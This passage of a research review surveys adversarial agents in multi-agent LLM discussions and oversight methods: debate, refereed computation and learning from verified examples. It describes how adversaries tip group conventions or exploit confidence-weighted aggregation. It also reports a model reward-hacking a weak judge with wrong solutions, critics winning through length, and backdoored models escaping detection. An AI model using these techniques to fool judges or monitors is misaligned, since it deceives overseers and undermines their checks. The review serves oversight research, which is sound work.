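The Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents, while 67% is a majority. Some of the variation comes from the set-up, since the Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings and the others five. But the models also treated the two letters differently. Llama 3.1 had no significant preference in its first choice, so a test of single agents without any history would have missed its bias. After two failed matches, it chose M 85% of the time, but after the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

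*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, found even larger differences. It used a mathematical model of large populations, checked against simulations with language models. Among DeepSeek agents choosing words for emotions, a minority of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change required more than 63%. In small populations, the share needed also depended on the population's size.

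An adversary can exploit these differences by moving a group to an intermediate convention first. Flint and colleagues found cases where each step needed only a minority of committed agents, although the direct change needed a majority or was impossible. But fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate step reduced the total number of committed agents required. Still, a developer who tests a convention against one rival cannot assume it is safe against others.

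Groups may also be vulnerable because their members are stubborn. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021, *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*) found in a theoretical model that the critical share can be very small when individuals seldom change their views. Making agents harder to persuade might therefore not protect a convention, though it should help on factual questions.

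### Keeping some independence

The simplest way to preserve independence is to vote before the discussion and keep the result. Li and colleagues calculated that in their experiments, which had no adversary, this would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, a net loss of 553 right answers. It would be better overall only if a collapse did at least 3.2 times as much harm as a missed correction. They also tried keeping the first vote only when a model seemed at high risk of collapse. When they tuned this rule for the best overall result, it never kept the first vote.

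When an adversary is present, the early vote looks much better. For four of the five models that Amayuelas and colleagues tested, it would have avoided losses of 9 to 30 percentage points. Whether to keep the early vote therefore depends on how often adversaries take part. For example, if discussion gains 5 points in ordinary sessions and loses 20 in those with an adversary, keeping the early vote is better once more than one session in five has an adversary.

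Developers can also restrict which agents hear each other, or let each agent decide which answers to ignore. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested both with four strong honest agents, two weaker honest ones and one adversary. In an existing method, agents favour answers from agents that report high confidence, and the adversary always claimed complete confidence. In the paper's own method, each agent scores the answers it receives and discards up to three that it rates below its own. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy before and after discussion.

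| Who hears whom | Common sense, confidence reported by sender | Common sense, scored by receiver | Mathematics, confidence reported by sender | Mathematics, scored by receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears everyone | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Fewer links, chosen for robustness | 83% → 39% | 83% → 78% | 79% → 48% | 77% → 80% |
| Random links | 83% → 23% | 84% → 78% | 80% → 41% | 81% → 77% |

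The scoring method mattered far more than how the agents were linked. When agents trusted reported confidence, removing links made the collapse on common-sense questions less severe but did not help in mathematics. The strong agents in the common-sense test were GPT-5, so even a capable model did badly under a procedure that rewarded the adversary's confidence, though that test had only 30 questions. Scoring by the receiver also depends on honest agents recognising wrong answers, and a sufficiently persuasive wrong argument would still earn a high score.

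Adding honest agents produced mixed results. With one adversary in each group, final accuracy rose as Amayuelas and colleagues increased the group size from two agents to six. But accuracy still fell by a similar proportion from round to round within each debate, so the extra agents diluted the adversary's vote more than they reduced its power to persuade. In Berdoz and colleagues' number game, larger groups also found it harder to agree at all. Extra agents would probably help more if they voted before reading the adversary's arguments, since each would then add an independent judgement.

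## Can one honest participant be enough against many dishonest ones?

One honest participant can be enough if the combining rule depends on checking claims instead of counting votes. Dishonest participants win a vote once they hold a majority, but a judge who can add will reject the claim that 14 + 9 = 27 even if 99 participants make it. A judge rarely has the time or skill to check everything, so the participants have to narrow their dispute to something the judge can check.

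### Refereed computation

Suppose a client has two cloud servers run the same long program, and they return different results. The client's own computer is too slow to run the program again. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) showed how the client can still identify the correct result if at least one server is honest. The client acts as a referee and looks for the first step on which the servers disagree.

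Suppose two servers are asked to add 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6. The honest server answers 31 and the dishonest one 35. The referee then asks both for their running totals at a few points.

| Running total after | Honest server | Dishonest server | Where the first disagreement must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 numbers | 31 | 35 | Somewhere in the eight numbers |
| 4 numbers | 9 | 9 | At the fifth to eighth number |
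| 6 numbers | 23 | 27 | At the fifth or sixth number |
| 5 numbers | 14 | 14 | At the sixth number |

Both servers agree on a total of 14 after five numbers, so the referee can settle the dispute about the whole sum with a single addition. It looks up the sixth number, 9, adds it to 14 and gets 23, which exposes the dishonest server.

The dishonest server cannot avoid detection by inventing intermediate totals. Both servers start from zero and end with different results, so at some step their totals must stop matching. Each question halves the range that contains such a step. A computation with a million steps takes about 20 questions, and one with a billion takes about 30.

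In a real program, the equivalent of a running total is the entire contents of the computer's memory, which is too much to send, so the servers send a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from those contents. The hash must be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two sets of contents with the same fingerprint. Otherwise a server could commit to one set and later present the other. According to *Dave* (2024), which describes a decentralised version, the referee needs little more than this hash, an agreed starting state, an agreed rule for each step, and the ability to verify one step.

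The method also works when dishonest parties greatly outnumber honest ones. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) explains that the referee finds the first step where the remaining parties disagree, works out the correct result of that step, and eliminates those that got it wrong. Each round eliminates at least one dishonest party and no honest ones. With 99 dishonest parties and one honest one, the honest party's answer is the only one left at the end. However, the honest party's work grows in proportion to the number of parties, so an adversary with many forged identities can delay the answer but not change it.

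If every party gives the same wrong answer, no one disputes it and the referee accepts it. If all the models share a flaw that leads them to the same wrong answer, a referee would therefore miss the error, as a vote would.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) applies the idea to choosing the more accurate of two AI models. In its example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking a prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment. Two competing provers report the models' predictions and the true results for a sample of cases. If the provers disagree about any value, the learner checks one disputed value and relies on the prover that reported it correctly. A more elaborate version halves the range of cases, much as in the sum above, and can detect even a tiny difference in accuracy with a single experiment. With only one prover, the learner would have to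 test almost every possible case.

The learner must be able to choose which case to check. If it can only draw random cases with known answers, it needs at least 1/η of them to keep its excess error below η, because the dishonest prover may have lied about a case that never comes up. For an excess error of 0.1%, that means at least 1,000 cases instead of one. If the provers can only query the models, they may also have to try nearly every possible input to detect the smallest differences.

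### Debate before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a similar procedure for questions that have no fixed program. Two AI agents each give an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. The judge might be told to reward whichever agent said the most useful true thing. Both agents may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a lie. Developers would use debates to train the agents, which could then answer questions without debating.

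In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until neither expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument, so it can be short even if a full comparison of Alaska and Bali would fill a book. A debater who switches to a new answer, such as Hawaii, loses.

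Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep every part of a false story consistent, while an opponent needs to expose only one flaw. They say only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

They also prove a result about an idealised debate. The judge is a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can solve only fairly easy problems. If one agent supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With two agents taking turns, the correct answer to question q is yes if

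∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge decides for her. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, optimal debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the winner of a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

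The result assumes that the agents have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge always evaluates the final statement correctly. Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy for debates with human judges. They add a condition for questions about material the judge has not seen, such as a very large image. The agents may reveal small parts of it, but debate works only if they cannot falsify what they reveal.

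"AI safety via debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits. One agent named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels from the image, six in all. The judge was an image classifier that saw only those pixels. The classifier recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. With debate, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images, even against the most effective of the nine possible lies. It won only 74.4% of the time when the liar did not have to commit to one digit in advance.

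Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the agents could reveal only bright pixels. The honest agent could not refute a false claim of an 8 by showing the judge a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Real agents have limited computing power, which creates the obfuscated-arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors, which could take an impractically long time to find.

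Alice dishonestly claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range where Alice's claim is true. Even if he guesses correctly, she can divide that range into ten more. If he guesses right one time in ten, he will find the flaw after three rounds in only one debate in 1,000.

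An honest debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite human debates from 2020 in which such arguments arose without anyone designing them. An honest server in refereed computation avoids this problem because it has run the whole program and knows every intermediate result.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proposed an earlier remedy, a form of debate that the honest side can win with limited computing power. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works, which loses much of the efficiency of following a single line of argument.

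Prover-estimator debate keeps the single line of argument but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now estimates how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to Bob's error.

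In the example with ten ranges, suppose exactly one of Alice's claims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that one of these estimates is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, an average of

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Her obfuscation therefore earns her nothing. (This simplified version assumes that the true answer comes out after one round. In the full version, Bob's next set of estimates takes its place until the judge decides in the last round.)

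The same example shows the main weakness of the method. Suppose all ten claims are true and Bob dishonestly gives the same estimates. Alice is certain to gain only 0.1, and over several rounds the advantage of honesty can shrink to almost nothing. Bob's estimates for the separate claims are nearly right, but his conclusion about the claim as a whole is completely wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stable arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on small errors. An argument has stability ρ if changing each smaller claim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. If a conclusion requires ten claims to all be true, ρ is 10. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, the conclusion that most studies find it effective has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. Training needs on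 the order of ρ^d debates of d rounds to detect the advantage of honesty. For three rounds, that is about 1,000 debates for the ten claims and 64 for the drug studies.

The reply still makes several assumptions:

- The honest prover can find a stable way to divide the argument and knows the answer to every smaller claim. If it can't, the method rejects a true claim, but it does not reward a false one.
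- The human judge is right about the claim that the debate ends with. A systematic human error would become part of what the agents learn.
- Training reaches the equilibrium that the theory describes. The guarantee also covers average rewards over many questions, not the verdict in each debate.
- Each claim splits into only a few smaller ones. The bound on Bob's extra work contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q smaller claims, which is already about a billion when q is 10.

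Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected an error in the original theorem's definition of stability. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable in this sense, because one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematics and reserving debate for less exact claims.

### What could the judges in experiments verify?

Early experiments with language models often hid the evidence from the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave a story to the debaters but not to the judge, who had to answer questions about it. Judges did better after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched it word for word, so the judge had some evidence that a debater could not invent.

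Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, code and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller, and it did not consistently beat a judge that answered alone. Much of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from revealing evidence the judge could not otherwise see.

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested a judge that had nothing to check the agents' claims against. One agent neutrally explained the correct answer to a question, while another argued emotionally for a common falsehood, such as the claim that sharks cannot get cancer. The judge read one statement from each and chose between them. The study tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each playing all three roles. Even the smaller models sometimes persuaded the judge to accept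 the falsehood with high confidence. Such errors were least common when the statements were 90 to 120 words long. The honest agent was at a disadvantage because it was told not to persuade and could not reply. The study therefore shows that a judge may accept a confident lie, but it did not measure how often a rebuttal would have exposed the lie.

Human judges improved in a newer test with rebuttals. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and asked them about unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half started with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three short turns each. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after the debate.

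| Judge | Procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Group of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people after debate and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was the loss for Gemma. The judges decided from the arguments, with no step for checking sources. People still did better after hearing both sides, but an individual's verdict was wrong about 42% of the time. Increasing panels of language models from three judges to seven did not significantly improve their accuracy under any of the voting or discussion methods.

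*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that checking matters. A strong model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a copy of it acted as a critic who could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this setup with one that had no critic. They measured how well the judges recognised both correct and incorrect solutions, and checked how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself.

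| Debater and judge | Change in the judge's score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | +7.3 to +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
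| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the first three pairs, the judge tested the critic's objection, for example by working through an input on which the code supposedly failed. In the last two, it often just summarised the objection. The critics in those pairs were also no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. Because both problems occurred together, and in only two of five pairs, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

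One critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals had no measurable effect. On the coding problems where debate had helped, adding a second adviser to argue for a solution, which gives the judge more text to read but no independent check, did not help as much as adding a critic.

Weak judges may also find adversarial arguments hard to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The collaborative format raised the weakest judge's result by an average of 6.3% over debate, but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%.

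These experiments tested debaters that had not trained against the judge. Training is riskier, because a debater rewarded for winning can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy declined after an early peak. When a critic was trained alongside the model, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the rewards came from the true answers.

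This worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. A judge can check a specific error that the critic claims to have found in a calculation, but the critic can win without finding one if the judge mistakes a long critique for a sound one.

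### Choosing among answers with a few trusted examples

In statistics, a small set of trusted data can play the same part as the referee's single check. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) asked what a program can learn when most of its data is corrupted. The program cannot always find the right answer, but under suitable conditions it can produce a short list that contains an answer close to the right one. They call this list-decodable learning.

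Suppose 200 of 1,000 readings are honest and lie close to 10. An adversary invents four more groups of 200, close to 30, 50, 70 and 90. The mean and the median are both about 50. It is impossible to tell from the readings alone which group is honest. But if at least 20% of the readings are known to be honest, a program can list the centres of the five groups, and one of them must be about right.

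Now suppose the defender obtains five verified readings, all close to 10. Adding them to the other 1,000 lowers the mean only from 50 to 49.8, so they are almost useless for dilution. But comparing them with the five candidates identifies 10 as the right one. Charikar and colleagues call this combination of a few verified points and a large untrusted set the semi-verified model.

The list is short because each candidate needs enough supporting data. If the honest share is α, no more than 1/α separate groups can be as large as the honest one. An adversary can put corrupted points near the honest ones, but these shift the answer only a little, because points that would shift it a lot differ enough from the honest ones to form a separate group.

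The number of verified points needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, m. As a simple illustration, suppose each verified point rules out any given wrong candidate half the time, independently. After k points, the expected number of wrong candidates left is

(m − 1)/2^k.

With 1,000 candidates, ten points leave about one wrong candidate, and 17 leave fewer than 0.01 on average.

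A handful of verified points cannot accurately estimate an answer made up of thousands of numbers. The untrusted data therefore supplies candidate answers, and the verified points are used to select the right one. However, *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods produced only rough candidates, so the final answer was rough too.

Corruption therefore still reduces accuracy. For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues bound the error at roughly σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the honest data and α is the honest share. When that share falls from 20% to 0.1%, the bound grows from about 2σ to 32σ. More honest data can improve accuracy even when the verified points are already enough to choose among the candidates.

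The verified examples also have to include some that the candidates answer differently. Suppose one candidate is a clean language model and another is the same model with a backdoor. Both give the same answers to ordinary prompts, so a thousand verified examples without the trigger would not reveal which model has the backdoor.

### A cheap check that nobody can forge

Refereed computation, debate and learning from a small verified set all depend on a check that takes the judge little effort and that an adversary cannot forge.

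| Method | What the judge checks | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refereed computation | One step of a program | All servers give the same wrong answer, or an adversary finds two states with the same hash |
| Judged debate | One small claim or piece of evidence | Nobody can locate the flaw, the evidence is false, or the judge rewards style |
| Small verified set | Candidate answers against verified examples | An adversary corrupts the verified examples, or the candidates differ only on other inputs |

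Such checks are common in arithmetic and code, and for quotations when the original document is available. They are less common for forecasts, matters of taste and private events. For example, Irving and colleagues note that a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody can show the judge the coin.

When a check does exist, adding honest participants raises the chance that at least one of them notices the flaw and can point to it, whether or not they could win a vote. If each honest critic would independently find the flaw 30% of the time, at least one of five would find it 83% of the time. This holds even among a hundred dishonest critics, provided that the judge has time to check every objection. Adding critics who share the same blind spot would help little.
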